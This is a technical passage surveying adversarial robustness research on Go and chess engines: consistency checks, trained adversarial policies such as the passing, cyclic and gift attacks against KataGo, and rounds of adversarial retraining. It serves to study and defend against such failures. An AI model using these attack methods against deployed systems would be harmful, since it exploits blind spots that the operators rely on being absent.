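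A tester can separate the two kinds of failure by playing the neglected move and searching again from the new position. If a short search now gives the right estimate, the main problem was the policy. If the estimate is still wrong, the tester can continue down the correct line until it changes, which shows how far ahead the search needed to look. The hint that Lan and colleagues gave their examiner works like the first step of this procedure. In Husna and Müller's hard endgame puzzle, that step would not have been enough, because KataGo's estimate for the winning move also stayed below 40%.

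### KataGo with 1 to 50 visits

Lan and colleagues repeated their added-stone attacks on KataGo with different amounts of look-ahead, measured in visits. One visit is the same as using the network alone. They used the 19 games from AlphaGo Zero's training and an error margin of 0.5.

| Visits | Value attack: one stone / two stones | Boards tried | Policy attack: one stone / two stones | Boards tried |
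|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 100% | 1,016 | 84% / 100% | 18,347 |
| 5 | 89% / 95% | 4,454 | 100% / 100% | 3,309 |
| 10 | 89% / 95% | 6,501 | 95% / 100% | 6,666 |
| 25 | 84% / 89% | 18,516 | 79% / 100% | 12,466 |
| 50 | 53% / 58% | 76,426 | 21% / 68% | 89,512 |

The paper's abstract says that two added stones made KataGo with 50 visits play a losing move in 58% of these games. The table gives 58% for value attacks and 68% for losing moves, so the abstract appears to quote the wrong figure.

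These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 19 games. The 58% is 11 games and the 68% is 13, and 11 out of 19 is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 80%. The number of boards the attack had to try is more informative. Value attacks tried 1,016 boards per failure against the network alone and 132,000 against 50 visits. Policy attacks tried 18,000 and 131,000. Look-ahead therefore made value failures about 130 times harder to find, but losing moves only about 7 times harder.

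A very short search made KataGo's choice of move easier to attack. With five visits, the attack needed fewer than a fifth as many boards as it did against the network alone. Lan and colleagues concluded that a small search cannot recover from the network's bad outputs. One possible reason is that the move also depends on the value estimates of a few positions, which the added stones can also distort.

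The experiment stopped at 50 visits, though people often analyse games with hundreds or thousands. Testing larger searches would have created a different problem, because as the target's search approaches the examiner's 800 visits, the two become almost the same program and share more of their errors. Part of the fall in the success rate may therefore reflect closer agreement with the examiner rather than greater accuracy.

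### Leela with 1 to 3,200 visits

Fluri and colleagues repeated their recommended-move check on Leela at seven search lengths. The table shows the share of positions where the gap in q exceeded each limit.

| Gap above | 1 visit | 100 visits | 200 visits | 400 visits | 800 visits | 1,600 visits | 3,200 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 53.9% | 31.5% | 26.8% | 19.5% | 12.8% | 10.5% | 6.5% |
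| 0.1 | 32.9% | 7.7% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 11.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.07% | 0.04% | 0.03% | 0.02% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| 0.75 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.5% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

The first hundred visits did most of the work on large errors, eliminating about 96% of the gaps above 0.25 and 98% of those above 0.5. After that, progress was steady but slow. Fluri and colleagues found that the logarithm of the number of failures fell almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of visits, which means that the failure rate roughly follows a power law:

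failure rate ≈ k · N^(−α).

The exponent α can be calculated from any two columns. Between 100 and 3,200 visits, a 32-fold increase, the share of gaps above 0.05 fell from 31.5% to 6.5%, so α = ln(31.5/6.5) / ln(32) ≈ 0.46. For gaps above 0.25, α = ln(0.5/0.03) / ln(32) ≈ 0.81. Doubling the visits therefore reduces the share of gaps above 0.05 by about 27% and the share above 0.25 by about 43%.

The second exponent is uncertain because the published figures are rounded. 0.03% could be anything from 0.025% to 0.035%, and 0.5% anything from 0.45% to 0.55%, so rounding alone allows exponents from 0.74 to 0.89. For gaps above 0.5, the later entries are given only as "<0.01%", which is too vague for a fit. If the trend for gaps above 0.25 continued to a million visits, about three positions in a million would still fail, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

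The small gaps may fall more slowly because some of them are normal drift in the forecast, which a longer search doesn't remove entirely.

The table may also overstate how much the search corrects. Most visits in the search before the recommended move pass through that move, so the search after it examines many of the same positions. If the network misjudges those positions, the two scores can agree even though both are wrong. A longer search increases this overlap. Rotating the board would be a better test in this respect because it changes the network's inputs, but the paper reports no comparable series for rotations.

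### Better evaluation or a longer search

A longer search and a better evaluation could both make a program more consistent. Fluri and colleagues' tests of Stockfish 15.1 help separate the two effects. This table gives the share of gaps above 0.25.

| Check | Neural, 81,000 positions | Handcrafted, 81,000 | Handcrafted, 4.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the recommended move | 5.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
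| Exchange colours | 4.7% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Play the only legal move | 2.8% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Rotate or reflect | 3.6% | 12.4% | 1.2% |

With the handcrafted formula, searching about 50 times as many positions cut these gaps by a factor of about 3 on the first three checks and 10 on rotations.

At equal search length, the formula did slightly better than the network on the first two checks and much worse on the other two, although the network version wins a large majority of games between them. The quality of the evaluation therefore mattered only for some kinds of error, and a large enough search more than compensated for the worse formula on all four checks.

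### When the policy and the value disagree

AlphaZero's training formula scores the accuracy of move probabilities and value estimates separately and does not require them to agree. A network can therefore give a high probability to a winning move while estimating that the position is lost. Checking for this contradiction takes little compute because it requires only the network's own outputs.

Grupen and colleagues studied value-function errors in three games small enough to have been solved: tic-tac-toe, tic-tac-toe on a 4-by-4 board, and Connect Four. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, they compared the network's value estimate with the true value of every legal position. The program quickly learned to play perfectly with look-ahead, but its value function remained wrong in many positions. In about 4% of them the squared error was above 3, as when the network scored a won position below −0.73. The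 errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never reached in training.

To find such positions in the two larger games, the researchers made trained programs play 100,000 games using the moves that their search rated least likely, which led to endgames that normal play avoids. They collected 10,241 misjudged positions in the 4-by-4 game and 52,768 in Connect Four. The average squared error in Connect Four was 2.36, equivalent to scoring a won position at −0.54. The researchers kept only positions with a squared error above 1, so this average describes only the failures.

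They also measured the disagreement itself. They turned the values of the positions after each move into probabilities,

π_v(a) = e^v(a) / Σ e^v(b),

where v(a) is the value for the player who makes move a and the sum covers all legal moves. They then calculated how far these probabilities were from the search's own, π_p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ π_p(a) · ln(π_p(a) / π_v(a)).

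Zero means the two sets of probabilities are identical. The average was 1.41 on the misjudged 4-by-4 positions and 0.975 on those from Connect Four.

These numbers are hard to interpret because D can be well above zero even when both outputs are right. Suppose one of seven moves in Connect Four wins and the other six lose, the value function is exactly correct, and the search always chooses the winning move. The formula for π_v gives the winning move a probability of only e / (e + 6/e) ≈ 0.55, so D = −ln(0.55) ≈ 0.59. This may be why a network that trained on every kind of tic-tac-toe position and had far fewer value errors still scored high on disagreement. The comparison with the true values is better evidence of a problem.

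Grupen and colleagues say that search masks these failures. In tic-tac-toe, a search of 25 visits can often reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the correct value. A search from the middle of a Go game rarely gets that far, so the same amount of look-ahead may not hide errors in Go even if it hides them in small games.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network may do some looking ahead before the tree search begins. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela's network on puzzles that it solved without search. They used three methods:

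- They replaced the network's internal data for one square with data from a slightly altered board. Replacing the data for the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move.
- They blocked the transfer of information from that square to the square where the first move lands. This reduced the probability of the correct first move far more than blocking the other transfers in the same part of the network.
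- They trained a simple program to predict the player's second move from the network's internal data, and it often succeeded.

So an estimate "without look-ahead" can already depend on future moves the network has computed. But the experiments tested the policy and don't show how much the value function uses this computation.

The network may work out the right line and still not recommend it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network, which has 15 layers, and converted the data after each layer into move probabilities. In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first after an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. When they repeated the 2024 tests on the forgotten puzzles, the results were similar, with somewhat smaller effects,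 so the internal look-ahead appeared to be working.

The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues argue that the last layers apply a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. To test this, they altered the network's internal data to put less weight on the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles.

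This is good evidence that a preference for safety affects the output, but weaker evidence that it explains the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also let the network solve 34% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often require sacrifices, so more aggressive play alone will solve more of them. The change made the network solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved.

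The value function was usually right where the policy was wrong. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the network's choice. In one example, the player to move can win by sacrificing a rook. The network gave the original position a 4.5% chance of a win and a 72.4% chance of a loss (q = −0.68), but after the sacrifice it gave a 97.9% chance of a win (q = 0.98). The policy gave the sacrifice a probability of 12% and its top-ranked move 40%. By the PUCT calculation above, if the two moves had equal estimated values, the search would try the sacrifice after three visits to the top-ranked move, so a short search makes even a severe error of this kind in the network's output nearly harmless.

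Search corrected most of these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93% of the visits on average and was the most visited in 99.4% of cases. With default settings, Leela also solved the puzzles given enough visits, although it needed more than it would have with the policy from the second-to-last layer.

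### Plaskett's puzzle

Finding the right move in a composed chess problem can take a much deeper search. Plaskett's puzzle is an endgame study in which White wins by giving up first a knight and then a newly promoted queen. In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022) compared Stockfish with Leela on this puzzle, and Stockfish did better.

PUCT is a likely explanation. Leela's search depends on its policy to suggest moves, and the policy is likely to give a low probability to giving away a knight or a new queen, because such moves are usually mistakes. Stockfish doesn't depend on such suggestions, and it examines far more positions in the same time. Leela's failure to find Zhou and Riis's five-move checkmate after more than a million visits may have a similar cause. Stockfish can also miss moves, since it discards lines that look unpromising, and one puzzle can't show which engine misses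 more. But a long Stockfish search is a useful second check when a tester suspects that Leela has overlooked a move, because it doesn't use Leela's policy to choose which moves to examine.

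## Testing whether an opponent can steer the game into the error

A program can misjudge a position without ever losing a game because of it. An opponent chooses only half of the moves, so it can exploit the error only if the program's own moves help lead to the misjudged position and the error then makes the program lose. To test whether this can happen, Wang and colleagues trained a second program, called an adversarial policy or adversary, to beat KataGo with legal moves.

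### Training an opponent for one program

The method depends on the target staying the same. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, explain that once one player's strategy π is frozen, the game becomes a problem for a single player, and ordinary training can search for the best response to π. If u(σ, π) is the average result of strategy σ against π, then

best response to π = the σ with the largest u(σ, π).

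Nobody can calculate the best response to a Go-playing agent, but any trained opponent's win rate gives a lower bound on the best response's win rate. If an adversary wins 72% of its games in the long run, the best possible opponent would win at least 72%. A failed attempt to train an adversary shows much less, because a better one might still exist.

Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal parameters. Anyone with a copy of the program can do the same. They gave the adversary a much smaller network than KataGo's, with random starting parameters, and trained it with an adapted version of KataGo's training method.

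In self-play, a network learns from both sides' moves. The adversary instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from positions on its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

On its own turns, the adversary's search chooses moves with the usual PUCT formula, but on KataGo's turns it samples a move from KataGo's policy. Suppose a trap wins if KataGo replies at one point and loses after any other reply, and KataGo's policy gives the losing reply a probability of 0.95. An ordinary search that finds the correct reply scores the trap at −1, because it scores the trap by KataGo's best reply. The adversary's search scores it at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

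The simpler model of KataGo in the adversary's search tree treats it as if it had no look-ahead. An accurate model would run KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, which multiplies the compute by KataGo's number of visits. The researchers mostly used the simpler model, even against opponents that did search.

An adversary with random parameters would lose every game to a strong KataGo and have little to learn from. The adversary therefore started against an early KataGo network and moved to a later one whenever it won more than half of its games. After eleven networks, it reached the strongest one, released in 2022. The researchers then raised that network's visits in steps from 1 to 131,072, and for most steps required a 75% win rate before moving on.

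An opponent could also beat KataGo by playing better Go, but that would not reveal a specific weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for circular results, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and weak humans beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary. On a public Go server, the adversary played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

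### The passing attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 KataGo network playing without search. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the large area that KataGo surrounded. KataGo then passed too early, the adversary also passed, and KataGo lost because of the scattered stones under Tromp-Taylor rules.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move in each game, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The network predicted an average lead of 134.5 points, although KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's smaller network predicted these results almost perfectly, so the positions are not inherently too hard for a neural network. Wang and colleagues think that KataGo's training games contained too few positions like these.

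A small search of 32 visits was enough to stop the adversary from exploiting KataGo. The researchers also blocked the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The defended KataGo was about as strong as the original in games between the two, but the ban created a new weakness in standoffs where whoever plays first loses stones and passing is correct.

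### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the defended version, and it learned to capture cyclic groups. Their Go expert described one game in detail, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits:

1. White, the adversary, played poor opening moves, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10.
2. From move 20, White built a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal judgement the group was dead. Elsewhere White played near the edges and left the centre to Black.
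3. Black surrounded the small group, and the surrounding stones joined up into a ring.
4. From move 74, White used the apparently dead stones and others outside the ring to encircle it. This took more than 100 moves.
5. Until White's move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Black played elsewhere, and after move 189 nothing could save it.

The expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move. KataGo was trapped because each step fit ordinary good play. Surrounding a dead group is normally sensible, and a player who dominates an area can usually ignore a few enemy moves there.

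After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was attacking large groups that had few liberties, often by setting up many kos around them. These traps worked when KataGo played without search, but almost never when it used 4,096 visits. Cyclic attacks became the adversary's main strategy at around 270 million steps. It learned to beat longer searches consistently only towards the end of its training, when its traps took more moves to close.

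| KataGo's setting | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search, defended | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, defended | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits, passing allowed | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits, passing allowed | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits, passing allowed | 50 | 72% |

The similar results with and without the defence show that the adversary was not exploiting the ban on passing. The last two rows are less precise because they cover only 50 games each. They are compatible with true rates of about 69% to 91% and 58% to 84%, so the fall from 82% to 72% could be chance.

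Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training the 2022 network, but less than 2% as many games, because each game against KataGo with a long search takes a lot of computation. An earlier version of the adversary used 7.6% as much computation as the network and already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. The passing adversary used 0.13%.

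Longer search corrected some of KataGo's errors but not all of them. The Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the adversary, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in eight of the ten. The researchers then took five such positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

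### A misjudgement that play avoids

The adversary's win rate depends on how badly KataGo misjudges cyclic groups, how often it lets one form, and how well the adversary uses the opportunity. The expert examined ten games that the adversary lost at 1,600 visits. In all ten, the adversary had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the group at once or on its next turn with correct play, but it let KataGo escape. In the other six, KataGo broke out, usually with moves that a player would also make just to finish off a won game.

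The same happened when KataGo used a million visits. The adversary lost 9 of 50 games, but the expert found that it had held a winning position in 5 of those 9. It therefore brought KataGo into a lost position in at least 46 games (92%), though it won only 82%. When the researchers let the adversary model KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions, in some cases by simulating only 10 visits.

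A program can also avoid the trap without detecting it. The later adversary did poorly against a very early KataGo network, even though that network was a much weaker player. The expert attributed this to the early network often making defensive moves when far ahead, whether or not they were necessary. Some of these moves happened to save the large group, but the network did not seem to evaluate the danger any better. An adversary's low win rate is therefore weak evidence that a value function is sound, and a tester should also load the critical positions directly and check the estimates.

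### KataGo's estimate before the capture

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. In one game, the estimate swung wildly during a ko fight between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

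Wang and colleagues measured the error over whole games with the cross-entropy loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the program gave to the actual result. If a program gives itself a 99% chance of winning and then loses the game, p is 0.01 and the cross-entropy loss is 4.6. If it had given itself a 50% chance, the cross-entropy loss would be 0.69. The researchers tracked KataGo's estimates with 4,096 visits and compared them with its estimates in self-play. In games that the adversary won, the average cross-entropy loss was high for most of the game and fell close to the self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

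This curve overstates how long the value function was wrong about the position. For most of the game, KataGo could still have won, so a 99% estimate was roughly correct assuming perfect play. It was a bad forecast of KataGo's result against this particular opponent, which the network had no information about.

The clearest errors come between KataGo's last chance to save the ring and the capture, when the position is lost but KataGo's estimate is still high. The Go expert measured this interval in 25 games that KataGo lost at each of two settings, counting the moves in the fastest possible capture plus any delaying moves KataGo played. The average was 6.4 moves when KataGo used 1,600 visits against the earlier adversary, and 8.4 moves when it used 10 million against the final adversary. The final adversary seems to have learned to set traps further ahead, which are harder for a search to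 reach.

The interval can be much longer. When the expert played the attack himself against a KataGo bot on a Go server, the bot's ring could no longer be saved by move 189, but the bot did not resign until move 237.

### Two boards that differ by one stone

To find out what the network was responding to, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of boards. In one pair, taken from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. The change affected the score by at most one point and did not alter who was winning, which groups could survive, how many liberties they had or what the best moves were. Many KataGo networks still evaluated the two boards very differently. This is a consistency failure of the kind described earlier, and here a strong human player can also tell which estimate is wrong, because the ringed group is dead on both boards.

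The researchers then looked inside the 2022 network. Each layer produces 256 board-sized grids of intermediate numbers, called channels. The channels were fairly similar for the two boards up to layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three differed sharply across the entire board. The same channels stood out in a simple position the researchers had built by hand, and more faintly in one where the ringed group was safe. They did not stand out when the ring was already broken on both boards and the researchers moved an unrelated stone.

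A KataGo network later trained on cyclic positions differed from the 2022 network in the same channels, which supports the link. But the differences between the two networks began to grow at about layer 21, and the researchers warn that layer 26 may not be the root of the problem. The policy and the value function also share these layers, so the comparison cannot show whether the channels affect the policy or the value function more.

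KataGo's author, David Wu, has suggested a cause. The network may work out how safe a group is by passing information from stone to stone. On a ring, the information can go all the way round, and because the network does not track which stones it has already counted, it would count each liberty several times. For example, it might count nine liberties on a ring that has three, and so rate the ring as safe when it is close to capture. This explanation fits the overconfident estimates, but the activation experiment did not test it directly.

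### Other programs and human players

An attack that depended on a quirk of one network should fail against programs with different parameters, so the researchers played the adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it used a wrong model of its opponent.

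These rates are low, but a novice-level player would normally have no chance against either program. Some of the wins were also very large. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists two against Leela Zero by 354.5 and 367.5 points on a board with 361 intersections. The second margin equals the entire board plus komi. Thirteen wins are too few to determine which program is more vulnerable.

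People transfer the attack much better. The team's Go expert studied the adversary's games and then played the strategy without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo that other people ran. He also won after giving that bot nine handicap stones, extra stones placed at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

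These results suggest that the programs share a weakness in judging rings, and that the adversary won few games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo partly because it had trouble predicting their moves. A person can adjust the plan when the opponent replies unexpectedly. The human wins don't measure how often the programs would lose to an average player, though, since one expert played most of the reported games.

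### The dispute over what counts as an attack

Lan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues criticised each other's work. Besides objecting to the invented move history, Wang and colleagues argued that the added stones require an attacker to dictate KataGo's moves, and that such an attacker could simply make KataGo resign, without needing a subtle trap.

Lan and colleagues replied to the first version of the other paper, which contained only the passing attack. They argued that the attack's wins depended on how the Tromp-Taylor rules treat dead stones, and that the adversary had still lost to KataGo by realistic standards.

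Wang and colleagues answered that they had set KataGo to use these rules, under which it lost, and had switched off its options for more human-like passing. KataGo had also trained with these rules. Its author estimated that games played under them made up from a few per cent to as much as 20% of the training data, depending on how closely the rules had to match.

Both criticisms of the early experiments have some merit. The passing attack does show that the network's estimate was wrong, because the network receives the scoring rules as input and still predicted a large win. But a human referee would have awarded KataGo those games, so the attack provides little evidence of how well KataGo judges which groups live or die.

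The objection about scoring does not apply to the cyclic attack, because the adversary captures the large group and KataGo loses under any normal way of counting. The losing position also arises in play from an empty board, with KataGo choosing all of its own moves.

The added-stone tests are still useful because they measure something else. Lan and colleagues tested whether a program gives consistent answers on legal positions close to real games, however those positions were reached. That consistency matters to anyone who loads a position into a program and relies on its evaluation. Wang and colleagues tested whether an opponent can make the program lose. Each experiment can miss what the other finds. A misjudged board may never arise against a competent program, and an adversary trained to win is not rewarded for finding a second weakness once the first one works. Wang and colleagues found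 the cyclic attack only after they had blocked the passing attack.

Wang and colleagues also used artificial positions, including the hand-built ring and the board of separate black groups described earlier. They say such positions are useful for looking for blind spots, even if KataGo would never let an opponent reach them.

### AlphaZero and chess

Timbers and colleagues developed a similar attack at about the same time. Their adversary also queries the target during its search, and they designed it for games with hidden information, such as poker. They first checked the method on opponents whose weaknesses were known. Against a player that moved at random, it obtained at least 90% of the best achievable result in all twelve games they tried.

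Wang and colleagues then attacked a replica of AlphaZero. They report that their adversary won 90% of Go games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. A trained opponent can therefore exploit programs other than KataGo.

It is less clear how far this result applies to superhuman play, because the strength of DeepMind's replica is uncertain. It had never played KataGo or a human, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength at 800 visits by comparing it with other programs. Their estimates ranged from roughly the 300th-best human player to slightly above the best. This uncertainty does not affect their own results at ten million visits.

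No well-known study has trained an adversary that loses to amateurs but beats the chess engines Leela or Stockfish at full strength. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The rules of Go could be part of the reason. The cyclic adversary falls far behind, spends more than a hundred moves preparing a trap and recovers everything with one capture. A chess player who is that far behind will usually lose long before such a plan can work.

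Fluri and colleagues found serious errors by Leela in positions from real games, but they did not test whether an opponent could deliberately steer a game into such a position. The training method should carry over to Leela, which also has a policy that an adversary could sample during its search. A chess experiment could be informative even if the adversary never won, because an adversary that loses to amateurs but regularly draws with Leela would have found a serious weakness.

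## Retraining the network and testing it again

Once testers have found positions that a program misjudges, its developers can train the network on them. A full repair and test has five steps:

1. Collect positions of the kind that the network misjudges.
2. Start a small share of the self-play games from these positions, and keep training.
3. Run the old attack again and confirm that it fails.
4. Play the new network against the old one to confirm that it hasn't become weaker at ordinary Go.
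5. Train a fresh attack against the new network.

Step 2 makes rare errors matter more in training. If 0.08% of the training samples contain rings, and the network scores all of them at +1 when the result is −1, they add 0.0008 × 4 = 0.0032 to the average squared error. That is about 190 times as much as a thousand such samples would have added in KataGo's 2019 training data. The starting positions also have to be close enough to the capture for the games to end with the right result, because if both copies of the program misjudge the ring, they may play elsewhere and the wrong side may win.

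Testing whether the repair worked requires a new attack on the retrained network. The old adversary is a fixed program that repeats one plan, and a network can learn to answer that plan without learning to judge rings in general. The old adversary's win rate is only a lower bound on the best opponent's, so a win rate of zero doesn't rule out that a different opponent could win often.

### KataGo's own repair

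David Wu began retraining KataGo against cyclic attacks in December 2022. He started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions that imitated the original attack. As online players found other kinds of ring, he added positions containing those, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024, revised 2025).

The original adversary then won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network using 32 visits. Fifty losses are compatible with a true win rate of up to about 7%, but the attack clearly no longer worked as well as before. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the retrained network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

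Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on later networks, always giving their adversaries 600 visits per move. The last column compares the adversary's total training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, with the KataGo network's total training.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attack's win rate | Attack's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
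| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

KataGo remained strong at ordinary Go after the retraining. The researchers estimate that, with only 64 visits, the December 2023 and May 2024 networks both play above the highest human rating on record.

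In the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and expects to capture one back. But the recapture would recreate an earlier board, which the positional superko rule forbids, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Giving up the two stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

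In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer describes the error as a blind spot two or three moves deep in both the policy and the value function. When he changed the superko rule in the network's input, its predictions for these positions stayed the same even though their true value changed. Most consistency checks test for the opposite error, an estimate that changes when the true value does not. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises, because similar shapes are usually harmless in real games and the choice of superko rule almost never matters.

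In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. These results met the standard for a successful repair in step 3.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary for another 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 graphics processor running for one day). It learned to attack larger, more elongated rings, and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers estimate that training the May 2024 network took 41,511 GPU-days, so an attacker who already had the earlier adversary needed less than 1% as much computation to defeat the retrained network. The adversary was still improving when they stopped training it, so it might have won more often with more training.

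### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could add only attacks that somebody had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to exhaust the possible attacks by training KataGo and the adversary in turn. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they retrained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo.

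KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself. It learned moves only from its own turns, so a game against the adversary produced half as much data for the policy as a self-play game. The adversary's share of that data was therefore

0.18 / (0.18 + 2 × 0.82) ≈ 10%.

In preliminary tests, a share of at least 20% often made KataGo much weaker at ordinary Go, and a share of at most 5% slowed its progress against the adversary.

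In every round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against them. It rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though the adversaries played badly by normal standards.

To test the final version, the researchers trained the ninth adversary for longer than most of the others. They also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. One started from an early adversary that had not yet discovered cyclic attacks, and the other from the original cyclic adversary.

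| Attack on the final version | KataGo's visits | Attack's win rate | Attack's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth adversary in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Separate, from early adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Separate, from early adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Separate, from cyclic adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Separate, from cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

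All three exploited rings. The separate adversary that started from the early version got KataGo to build its ring partly out of bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. An opponent normally cannot cut this shape, because if they play in the gap, the defender connects at the other point. The adversary first surrounds the ring and then threatens to cut one of the joints. KataGo connects, which fills its own last liberty, and the adversary captures the ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of several loose adversary stones.

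The adversary searched more than KataGo in these games, with 600 visits against 512, but this does not fully explain its wins, because it still won 13% of games without any search.

The series also shows that testers who give up early may think a program is robust when a successful attack is just hard to find. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly once KataGo used 16 or more visits. If the researchers had stopped after one of those rounds, KataGo would have looked much safer. But the ninth adversary beat every earlier version of KataGo, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the three weaker adversaries probably got stuck refining a poor strategy. The original cyclic adversary had also learned to beat long searches only late in its training.

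The repeated retraining made the network somewhat weaker. At 4,096 visits, the final version was about 107 Elo points below the 2022 network, which won 66% of their games. The final version was still far stronger than any human.

### Replacing the convolutional network

Cyclic attacks had worked against several Go programs, all of which, as far as anyone knew, used convolutional networks. In a convolutional layer, each point receives information only from nearby points, so information takes many layers to cross the board. KataGo adds steps that summarise the whole board, but most of its processing is local. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge groups by a local method that fails on large rings.

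Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches of two points by two and lets each patch use information from any other in a single layer. They kept KataGo's inputs and outputs but trained the transformer only on games it played against itself, so it could not have inherited the weakness from KataGo's games.

Training took 563 GPU-days, far less than KataGo's training. The final network had 16 layers and needed a long search to play well. The researchers estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at about 32,768 visits. A version with 65,536 visits won two of three games against professionals and rose to ninth place on the KGS server.

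The original cyclic adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Including the original adversary's training, the attack took 4.7 times as much computation as training the transformer, partly because the transformer's training was so short.

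The researchers also trained a small convolutional network with the same method. It was highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the weakness that adversary exploited was not specific to transformers. In both networks, the weakness appeared early and did not decrease as they became stronger. The transformer was perhaps slightly more robust than the convolutional network at the same playing strength.

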